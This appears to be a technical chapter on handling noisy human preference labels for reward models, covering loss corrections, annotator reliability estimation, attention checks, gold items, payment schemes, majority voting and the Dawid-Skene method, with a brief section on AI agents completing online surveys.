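| 1% | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The tolerant loss treats a label that contradicts a confident prediction as a probable mistake and gives it less than a sixth of its usual weight. On close pairs, where a surprising label is less likely to be a mistake, the tolerant loss differs little from the usual one.

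The tolerant loss corrects the shrinkage caused by lapses. If 94.1% of labels favour A, the plain loss gives a gap of 2.77. The tolerant loss reaches its minimum at q = 0.941, which means p = 0.99 and a gap of 4.60, the same as careful annotators would have produced. Christiano and colleagues' 10% assumption works the same way.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the lapse rate ε, and overestimating ε makes the reward model overconfident. If the annotators were careful every time and 94.1% of them preferred A, then 2.77 was the right gap and the tolerant loss would inflate it to 4.60. If more than 95% of labels favour A, no finite gap is large enough to fit them under the tolerant loss, so training keeps widening the gap.

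Another correction, set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over many labels, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. But dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies random variation as ε approaches one half, where the labels contain no information and the formula breaks down. The guide suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. If lapses were the only source of error, these values would correspond to lapse rates of 10% to 40%.

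### When the error rate varies

Using a single ε for every pair assumes that the label is as likely to be wrong for an obvious choice between two short replies as for a difficult choice between two long ones. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. They first train the language model briefly, then alternate between improving it and improving the estimates of ε. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no influence on training, and if ε is above 0.5, the method can treat the label as reversed.

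With 40% of labels reversed in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, a one-billion-parameter model trained with Xu and colleagues' method ranked 70.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary direct preference optimization and 47.7% for the subtraction method at a fixed ε. But Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse using a formula of the same general type as the one their method learns, reversing the pairs that scored above a threshold. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a rule. Without added errors, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the model's responses beat those of its starting version no more often than before.

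The method also can't directly represent a preference for longer answers, because it uses only the size of the difference in length, not which response is longer. It can learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that those mistakes favour the longer response.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability for each annotator instead. The method needs several labels per pair, from which it infers the most likely true preference. It then checks how often each annotator matches that preference, gives more weight to the reliable annotators' labels, and repeats the process. In training, pairs get more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50, so contested pairs still have a substantial effect on training.

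Unlike Xu and colleagues, they used real human disagreement. On the MultiPref data, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. It lowered a Qwen model's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1% but helped in most of the other comparisons.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from identifying reliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who supplied the first label on a pair as one annotator, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on. Performance mostly improved on HelpSteer2 too. They think these groupings captured real differences in annotation, but much of the gain may have come from dropping or down-weighting contested pairs. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and left them out, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

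Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary and not necessarily the only correct answer. Someone with unusual but stable tastes can still look unreliable. If most annotators choose the longer response when they are tired, the few who read both will look unreliable too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. Some models allow an annotator's reliability to be negative so that they can correct the labels of people who consistently choose the worse response. But reversing every score and every annotator's reliability at once fits the labels equally well, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which version is right.

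Even ordinary lapses make it unclear what careful annotators would prefer. Suppose 59% of labels favour A. Careful annotators might prefer A by 60% to 40% with a lapse rate of 10%, or by 99% to 1% with a lapse rate of about 82%. B might even be the better response, if A is longer and enough annotators choose by length. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for any set of scores, some combination of attention and default habits would produce exactly the same choices. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some inconsistencies need different treatment from others, which extra parameters in a noise model wouldn't provide. Developers need something besides ordinary comparisons, such as gold items or repeated pairs, to separate inattention from preference.

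## Attention checks, gold items and repeated questions

Ordinary labels rarely show whether an annotator was paying attention, so developers mix in items that can. Suppose annotators are comparing chatbot answers about drug safety, including the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A developer could check their work in several ways:

| Check | Example | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
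| Explicit instruction | A sentence in the task tells the annotator to choose response 2 | Not reading the text | Lack of knowledge |
| Obviously worse response | One response is a pancake recipe | Random clicking | Skimming |
| Gold item | One response wrongly calls the combination safe | Lack of knowledge, attention lapses | Mistakes the annotator shares with whoever set the answer |
| Repeated pair | The same pair returns an hour later | Random clicking | Any consistent habit or mistaken belief |
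| Repeated pair with sides swapped | The pair returns with left and right exchanged | Random clicking, always choosing one side | Always choosing the longer response |
| Timing and run-length logs | The annotator judges two long answers in four seconds | Answers too fast for reading, long runs of one choice | Slow but inattentive work |

Anyone who reads the task can follow the instruction or reject the pancake recipe, so passing these checks is no evidence that an annotator knows what warfarin does. The gold item does test that knowledge, and pairing it with an easy check helps separate ignorance from lapses in attention. Someone who always rejects the recipe but keeps approving dangerous drug advice probably lacks the knowledge.

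A repeated pair is more informative if its sides are swapped. An annotator who chooses at random will repeat her choice about half the time either way. One who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent if the pair returns unchanged, but will contradict herself every time if the sides are swapped.

### Obvious checks and disguised ones

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold item has a nearly certain answer and looks like the ordinary items. If careful people would split evenly on an item, a wrong answer is no evidence of carelessness. Annotators who can recognize the gold items can be careful on those and careless on the rest.

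Researchers compared two kinds of attention check with 90 people on Prolific, who each judged which response was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks. Half of the participants saw these as ordinary-looking gold items, while the other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction on which response to choose. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. The researchers then compared participants' answers on the other seven pairs with the dataset's existing labels.

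| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap was four percentage points wider for the gold items, which supports the argument. But with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The people who failed the instruction check still gave the expected answer on 83% of the other pairs. If fully attentive annotators would do so 90.3% of the time, the lapse formula gives this group an average commitment rate of about 0.83, so discarding all their labels would mostly throw away careful work. Some of them may have had a good reason to fail. The researchers put the instruction at the end of the user's prompt, where an annotator could have mistaken it for part of the user's message to the chatbot.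 In one pair, following the instruction meant choosing a reply with tips for hurting an ex-partner online, although the annotators' task was to pick the safer reply.

The researchers suggest finding gold items cheaply by using a reward model to pick the pairs it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. A set of 100 pairs chosen this way could still contain several wrong answers, and some may reflect the reward model's biases, such as a preference for longer responses. They suggest having experts check the candidates. They also recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold items, because annotators can find ways to cheat when the set is small.

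### Screening 200 crowd workers

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Needle in a Haystack* study included the hour-long endurance task, first gave an entry test to 200 Mechanical Turk workers, all of whom had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had approval ratings of at least 99%. After some training, the workers judged three summaries of articles on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary was also in the article. The last summary came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

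| Result | Workers |
|---|---|
| Failed the attention check | 62 |
| Passed it but made more than one mistake on the summaries | 112 |
| Passed it and made one mistake | 18 |
| Passed it and made no mistakes | 8 |

Nearly a third of these highly rated workers failed to follow the instruction. Leaving them out raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41, so the check identified people whose answers were unusually erratic. But 81% of the workers who passed it still made more than one mistake. A "mistake" here means a different answer from the researchers', and some criteria, such as whether a summary captures the most important information, are partly a matter of opinion. The pay may also have contributed to the failures, since the test paid $1, or about $2 an hour by the researchers' figures.

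The 26 best workers went on to the endurance task, but passing the entry test didn't guarantee careful work later. According to timing logs, one of them submitted most of the ten tasks in less time than it would take to read the article at 130 words a minute. That is slow for silent reading, so a fast reader might sometimes beat it, but this worker also agreed with the others much less than they agreed with each other. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

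Timing was less useful as a filter for people who hadn't taken the entry test. On a later task, 276 such workers had an alpha of only 0.08. Keeping only the 25 who had spent long enough to read the text and had finished at least three items hardly changed alpha. Eight of the screened workers reached 0.53 on the same task. It is unclear whether they were also more accurate, because their ratings on a sample of 50 questions correlated with the experts' at 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65.

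### Passing by luck, failing by accident

Someone who flips a coin passes all of five two-option checks with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A careful annotator who slips on 3% of items fails at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. Allowing a mistake or adding more checks changes both probabilities. The last column of the table shows an annotator who lapses on 30% of items and is otherwise careful.

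| Rule for passing | Coin-flipper passes | Careful annotator fails | Annotator with 30% lapses passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3.1% | 14.1% | 39% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 18.8% | 0.8% | 80% |
| At least 9 out of 10 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 47% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 76% |

Ten checks with one mistake allowed remove more coin-flippers and keep more careful annotators than five checks with none allowed. No rule in the table works well for annotators who lapse on 30% of items. Most rules lenient enough for careful annotators also pass those who lapse this often about half the time or more, and such lapses are probably a more common problem than annotators who never read anything.

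The number of careful people a rule removes also depends on how many there are. Among 1,000 annotators, of whom 50 flip coins and 950 are careful, requiring five correct answers out of five would remove about 48 coin-flippers and 134 careful people, so nearly three quarters of those excluded would be careful.

### Careful people who fail

Developers usually don't know how often careful people fail a particular check, because they can't be sure who was careful. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, addressed a similar problem in finding tests that could tell people from AI agents. They first gave 12 candidate tests to 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests. A researcher who used those tests online without this comparison could have mistaken many ordinary participants for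 AI agents. Only 2.4% failed any of the five tests that worked best.

Knowledgeable people can fail gold items because the official answer is wrong, as many answers in Humanity's Last Exam probably were. If a developer requires a perfect score and one gold item has the wrong answer, the check will remove everyone who knows the right answer and keep some of those who don't. People with unusual tastes can also fail when the gold answer is just a majority opinion. Hartmann's filter relied on four difficult comments and removed five of the seven students, even though the students had scored higher on average than the people it kept.

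Consistency filters can also remove lenient annotators along with careless ones, as in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

Instead of excluding an annotator who fails a check, a developer could review more of her work or give her labels less weight. Whether to pay her is a separate decision. On Mechanical Turk, a rejected task earns nothing and lowers the worker's approval rating, so someone whose work is wrongly rejected can lose future work as well as pay. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the entry test, did not reject the work of those who failed it.

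### Comparing annotators with an expert

A company may want to know an annotator's commitment rate, η, as well as whether she passed a few checks. The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same items. In their paper on monitoring annotators, Liu and colleagues calculate how much this reveals about η.

Take a pair on which a careful annotator would choose response A with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability pₑ. By the lapse formula, the annotator chooses A with probability ½ + η(p − ½). The chance that she and the expert agree is then:

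½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Liu and colleagues define c as 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), which is close to 1 when both people clearly favour the same response and close to 0 when the pair is a close call for either of them. Over many pairs, the average agreement rate is (1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of c. If c̄ is small, even a large change in the annotator's care, η, barely changes the agreement rate.

The next table compares a fully careful annotator with one who lapses on 20% of items. It assumes that the expert's choices split the same way as careful annotators' choices do. The last column gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lapses, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging the careful annotator.

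| How careful people split | c̄ | Agreement, η = 1 | Agreement, η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 75.6% | About 240 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 60.0% | About 2,300 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 51.6% | About 97,000 |

Real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated how preferences split on each pair in four datasets, then calculated the smallest error any test could achieve, even one that used the true preference probabilities. On three of the datasets, an expert would have to audit between 100 and 500 items to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth had mostly clear pairs and needed far fewer.

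This is a best case, so a real audit would probably need more. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them would take up much of the expert's time. The company could have the expert do the labelling instead, but the expert's labels would also need checking.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

Liu and colleagues' alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice. When she lapses, her two answers match half the time. When she is careful, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for some wavering. Overall, the two answers match with probability:

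½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator contradicts herself on 5% of repeated pairs. This is how three annotators would do on 20 repeats:

| Commitment rate | Expected agreement | Expected matches out of 20 | Chance of at least 17 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.95 | 19.0 | 98% |
| η = 0.8 | 0.86 | 17.2 | 70% |
| η = 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.1% |

Twenty repeats are plenty to catch someone who clicks at random, but they usually miss an annotator who lapses on a fifth of her items. Detecting her with the same error rates as before would take about 60 repeats, compared with 240 expert audits on fairly clear pairs, and each repeat needs only an ordinary label. In Liu and colleagues' model, a repeat gives more information than an audit whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄.

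The formula doesn't include p, so in principle it doesn't matter how evenly the population splits on a pair. This is plausible if individuals have firm but differing views, as they might about whether a joke is funny, but less so if individuals also waver. The earlier annotator, who chose A 75% of the time and contradicted herself on 37.5% of repeats, would have a δ of 0.75.

The developer can't determine δ from the repeats alone. An agreement rate of 0.86 could come from an annotator with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, or from a fully careful one with δ = 0.28. The developer could estimate δ by giving the same repeats to a few trusted annotators under good conditions, or repeat only pairs on which careful people rarely change their minds.

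High self-consistency can also be misleading. Annotators who habitually choose the longer response, for example, will answer repeated questions consistently, and so may those who remember their earlier answers or use a chatbot to choose. To detect a consistent misreading of "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or analysing their answers to several items meant to measure the same thing.

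Repeating an item with small changes can reveal more than repeating it exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording the item to check whether the annotator is reacting to the phrasing, and changing the order to check whether she is picking whatever comes first. In their own small survey, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to items that differed only in wording. They argue that repeating even a small subset of items would be useful, though they don't know how small it could be.

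### Bonuses and proportional pay

A company can also pay annotators according to their results on these checks. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, which economists commonly use when one party pays another for effort it can't observe. The company chooses a payment rule, and the annotator then decides how careful to be, weighing the expected pay against the effort. Their benchmark is an ideal case in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is.

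One payment rule gives annotators a fixed bonus if they score above a threshold on the checks, and another pays them in proportion to their score. As the number of checked items n grows, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay and to slightly less than half with the bonus.

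The bonus does worse because it rewards an annotator for being just careful enough to clear the threshold. More checks make her score more predictable, so she can reduce her effort and aim closer to the threshold, where she can still lose the bonus through bad luck. Annotators in the model dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept that risk. If they didn't mind risk, proportional pay would achieve the ideal with any number of checks.

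The result describes what happens as the number of checks grows, so it doesn't show which rule is better with five or ten checks. It also comes from proofs and simulations, not a trial with paid annotators, who may not calculate their effort so precisely. In their paper on gold items, Liu and colleagues point out that an advantage of the bonus is that its threshold gives the company clearer control over how careful annotators choose to be. Payment rules may also work mainly by changing which annotators stay, as the stricter threshold in Hata and colleagues' experiment did.

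### Checks on specialists

Most of this evidence comes from crowd workers. Some projects also screen specialists, but that doesn't show how well the screening works. Mokhova and colleagues gave their programmers an eight-pair test that allowed no mistakes. Someone guessing between two options would pass 0.4% of the time. A programmer who slips on 3% of items would fail 22% of the time, so the test probably turned away some competent people. The researchers also checked the programmers' written explanations for signs of chatbot use, partly by comparing them with text from popular models. They didn't test whether either check led to better labels.

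Attention checks for specialists work better when they are easy for them but still require careful reading. For a pharmacist, this could be a long answer with one wrong dose in the middle. If she misses an error that she would certainly recognize, the likely cause is a lapse in attention, not a lack of knowledge. An out-of-place pancake recipe is a weaker check because she will notice it even when she is too tired to read a drug answer properly.

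Testing the limits of an annotator's knowledge is harder, because someone has to write difficult gold items and make sure the answers are right. Repeated pairs avoid that problem and are useful when nobody more expert is available to check her work.

### AI agents that pass

Researchers designed most of these checks to catch inattentive people, but an AI agent isn't inattentive in the same way. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that in 2025 Westwood, a political scientist, built an agent that could complete online surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer good evidence that a person did the work. Gold items and repeated pairs have the same weakness, since an AI agent may well answer a gold item about warfarin correctly and give the same answer to a repeated pair.

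Westwood showed that agents can pass, but did not show that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. Their distinction is reasonable, though one of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

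Estimates of how many agents there are vary widely between platforms. Zhang and colleagues gave their survey to people in person and to participants from seven online sources. On Prolific, 6% failed at least one of the five best tests, which wasn't significantly more than the 2.4% who failed in person. Among Mechanical Turk workers, 41% failed, though some of these were probably people who had pasted in text or looked up answers. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), looked only for text that a person probably hadn't written. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

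Response times alone can't establish whether bots took part in a study. One research team had suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might already have entered one of its Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted a critic's argument that these patterns weren't enough evidence of bots.

Platforms have responded by checking accounts and their behaviour as well as the answers. Prolific introduced a check for AI agents in February 2026 (Sinha, 2026, *What's New*). The check is on by default in Prolific's tool for AI annotation tasks, according to its help pages. Prolific also verifies participants' identity documents and offers researchers double their money back for any agents it misses. It says it has flagged 0.04% of more than a million submissions as the work of agents, which excludes any it failed to detect. Verasight,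 a survey company, limits how many surveys each person can take, checks their location and tracks their answer quality across surveys. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

These newer checks can also flag honest participants. Prolific reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its separate check on written answers. If 100 out of 10,000 participants used a chatbot and the check caught all of them, it would also flag about 59 people who hadn't, so about 37% of those flagged would be honest participants.

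Most of this work concerns surveys, and annotation may be harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent whose designer knew all their tests could evade them, but running it cost about six times what the survey paid. That cost is less of a deterrent in specialist annotation, which can pay $50 an hour or more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their tests may not detect a real person who gets help from a chatbot. An annotator who reads both responses, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks its choice herself could pass every check that she is human while submitting the chatbot's preference instead of her own.

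## Combining several labels for the same item

An annotator who loses attention on a fifth of her items will still pass most attention checks, so careless labels get through even strict screening. Developers can limit the damage by asking several people to label the same item and taking the most common answer. This works best when people make different mistakes, because a mistake that many of them share can become the most common answer.

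### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three annotators each give the right answer with probability p, independently of one another. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, give the equivalent sum for any odd number of annotators. It produces these results:

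| One annotator | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

Taking a majority vote raises accuracy when annotators are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. In Hartmann's pronoun study, where annotators were usually right, the majority vote reached 86.2% accuracy.

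### Why three votes gained only five points

On Reddit summaries, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. With p = 0.72, the formula predicts 81% agreement for a majority vote of three annotators, but Stiennon and colleagues measured only 77%.

The main reason is probably that the researchers' own labels were noisy. As in the earlier example, suppose each researcher picked the group's more popular answer on 84% of pairs, which fits their 73% agreement with each other. An annotator who picks that answer with probability a agrees with a researcher when both pick it or neither does, which happens at a rate of 0.84a + 0.16(1 − a). This rate is 72% when a is about 0.82. The majority vote of three such annotators would match the popular answer 91.8% of the time and agree with a researcher on 0.84 × 0.918 + 0.16 × 0.082, or about 78%, of pairs.

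The remaining difference of about one point could be chance, since the 73% has a margin of error of four points. It could also come from annotators making the same errors. If a fluent summary gets one detail wrong, two of the three annotators may miss it, and the majority label will then be wrong.

### When everyone gets the same items wrong

Shared errors matter much more when annotators lack knowledge than when their attention lapses. For example, crowd workers might choose correctly on 70% of pairs of answers about drug safety. They might know the better answer in every pair but flip a coin on 60% of the pairs, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% accuracy. A majority vote would then raise accuracy to 84% with five independent votes and 87% with seven, and accuracy would approach 100% with enough votes.

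Suppose instead that the workers are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, where the dangerous answer sounds more sensible than the safe one. Their average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%.

| Votes per pair | 70% on every pair | 80% on most pairs, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |
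| 13 | 94% | 81% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy peaks just below 81% and then falls back to 80%. A small group sometimes gets a hard pair right by luck, and this happens less often as votes are added. A single pharmacist who was right on 90% of the pairs would be more accurate than the combined vote of any number of these workers.

The average score on gold items is 70% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies. Breaking the score down by topic or difficulty might show the difference. When all five workers agree, they are wrong about 1% of the time if each is 70% accurate on every pair, but 11% of the time if they share the gap in their knowledge. In the second case, a developer who sent only the split votes to a specialist would miss some of the workers' worst mistakes.

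### An expert checks the crowd's votes

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, measured how often an expert would overrule a crowd. For a test set, six Prolific workers judged whether 1,200 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Each comment received three or six labels. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers.

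| Workers' votes | Comments | Expert agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

On average, the expert agreed with 84.6% of the individual workers who had judged a comment, so taking the majority label raised agreement by nearly four percentage points. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47). This would happen if the workers' mistakes were partly random and the expert made fewer of them.

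The expert rejected three of the 81 unanimous labels. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The low rate suggests the workers had few blind spots that the expert didn't share. But recognizing hostility in one's own language takes less specialized knowledge than recognizing a drug interaction, so the result may not carry over to medical answers.

Voting also can't fix a confusing question. In an earlier pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten workers whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. Some workers counted criticism of immigration policy as hostility and others didn't, so a vote would have mixed answers to two different questions. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In the next pilot, average kappa was 0.49,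 though the new wording may not explain all of the improvement, because the workers were a new group who had passed a qualification round.

### When votes shouldn't count equally

Purificato and colleagues prove that a plain majority vote is the best possible rule if all annotators are equally accurate, make mistakes equally often in both directions, and have an error rate below the share of items for which the rarer answer is correct. Preference labels easily meet the last condition if the software shuffles the two responses, because each side then holds the better one about half the time and annotators only need to do better than chance.

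A search for rare problems may not meet it. Suppose 5% of chatbot replies are dangerous and annotators misjudge 20% of replies. If two out of three annotators flag a reply, the odds that it is dangerous are:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.21

The vote against cancels one of the two flags, so only one counts here. Odds of 0.21 mean a 17% chance that the reply is dangerous, so most replies with two flags out of three are harmless. If all three annotators flag a reply, the chance is 77%. A developer might still want to review the replies with two flags, because missing a dangerous reply can be worse than checking several harmless ones.

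When annotators differ in accuracy, their votes should have different weights. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the best weight on a two-option question is ln(w / (1 − w)), where w is the annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One annotator with 90% accuracy should therefore outvote five with 60% accuracy, but not six.

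### The Dawid-Skene loop

A developer could measure each annotator's accuracy with gold items. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do without them in 1979, and Huang and colleagues built their reliability method on it:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, treating the guesses as true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to the annotators who now look more accurate.
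4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a simple version in which each annotator has a single accuracy. To work through one round by hand, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara judge the same ten pairs. All three agree on three pairs. Ana is outvoted on one pair, Ben on three others and Cara on the remaining three.

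Taking the majority as the truth, Ana is right on nine pairs out of ten, and Ben and Cara on seven each. Now return to the pair on which Ana was alone. The odds in favour of her answer are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.65

This is a 62% chance, so Ana's answer replaces the majority's. In the next round, each label counts as right in proportion to its current probability. Ana's estimated accuracy stays at about 90%, while Ben's and Cara's fall to 63%. The probability of Ana's answer on the disputed pair then rises to 75%. (Ten pairs are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to justify trusting Ana this much.)

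The full method keeps a table of errors for each annotator instead of a single accuracy score, which would hide how much more informative one of her labels can be than another. Suppose an annotator flags 60% of dangerous replies and only 1% of harmless ones. Her flag multiplies the odds that a reply is dangerous by 60, while the lack of a flag divides those odds by only about 2.5.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three, five or seven votes per item. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates an error table for each annotator, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage was about three points when no simulated annotator was deliberately wrong, and nine to eleven when annotators missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler rule that gave each annotator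 one weight was barely more accurate than the majority vote. It raised an annotator's weight whenever they agreed with the consensus, up to a maximum, and the typical mediocre annotator reached the same maximum as the typical expert.

### How the loop goes wrong

The loop has no outside evidence of which labels are correct, so it depends on the annotators' errors being independent. In the worked example, Ana might be the most careful of the three. But if all three tend to choose the longer response, she might just be the one who does so most consistently. The ten pairs of votes would look the same either way.

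The loop can also fail when annotators are good at different things. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the annotators are 80% accurate on one type of item and guess on the other, while the other half have the opposite strengths. These could be pharmacists and programmers who all judge both code and answers about drugs. If nearly all the items are about drugs, the programmers will look like random guessers, and the loop will give their votes little weight even on code. In Gao and Zhou's setup, which has 100 items of the rare type among 10,000, a plain majority vote handles both types well as the crowd grows, while the loop can keep making errors on the rare type. Running the loop separately for each subject would avoid this if the developer knows the subjects and has enough labels in each.

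One worker in Hakimi and colleagues' study labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, compared with 18% to 33% for the others. The same worker labelled comments that simply cheered for a party much as the others did, so no single error table could describe that worker well on both topics.

The method is also weak at scoring annotators with few labels. When Huang and colleagues applied it to 227 MultiPref annotators, most had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Those below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few pairs, so their scores are poor evidence of the quality of their work. A developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would dismiss many people because they were new.

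Simpler filtering may also provide some of the benefit. Huang and colleagues' full method, which includes extra weighting during training, raised a Llama model's win rate on difficult requests by 2.9 percentage points. Dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence raised it by 1.5 points without estimating anyone's reliability. On another benchmark, though, dropping those pairs slightly lowered the plain win rate, while the full method raised it.

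### Estimating reliability from single labels

The Dawid-Skene method needs several labels on many items, which most preference datasets don't have. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating reliability while they train the model. They assume that an annotator gives the model's own answer with some weight β and otherwise picks at random from the K options:

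P(label) = β × P(model gives this label) + (1 − β) / K

With two options, this is the earlier lapse formula with a separate commitment rate for each annotator. Training adjusts the model and every β together. The model learns from everyone's labels on similar items, so its predictions can replace the missing second and third votes. An annotator whose labels often contradict those predictions gets a low β and has less influence on the model.

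Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowd labels. In one task, workers decided whether comments between Wikipedia editors were personal attacks. In another, they rated such comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. These are the test accuracies for a model with 250 million parameters:

| Training method | Personal attacks | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item, ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.7% |
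| One label per item, REALM | 92.4% | 67.8% |
| All labels, ordinary training | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| All labels, majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% |
| All labels, Dawid-Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| All labels, REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% |

On personal attacks, REALM with one label per item did better than the Dawid-Skene method with all the labels. On toxicity, training on the majority vote worked less well than training on every label without combining them. But the researchers built these pools from the 150 workers who agreed most with the trusted answers and the 150 who agreed least, so gains would be smaller with an ordinary crowd. On an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

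None of these tests used preference labels, and choices between two options may be a difficult case for the method. On a two-option benchmark, REALM gave simulated annotators who were right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28 to 0.44, when the formula implies 0.8. It still ranked the annotators correctly and produced a much better model than ordinary training. The scores could therefore help in training but would be a poor basis for setting annotators' pay.

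Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply a similar idea to chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses and click on the one they prefer. No two users judge the same pair, and the developer can't make them take a test. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, while users who click at random choose it 50% of the time, about 37 choices from one user are enough to tell fairly reliably which kind of user they are. If attentive users prefer the stronger model only 60% of the time, about 150 choices are needed. The developer has to find the true win rate separately, for example from a few dozen expert labels. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a user is inattentive or the two models are close in quality.

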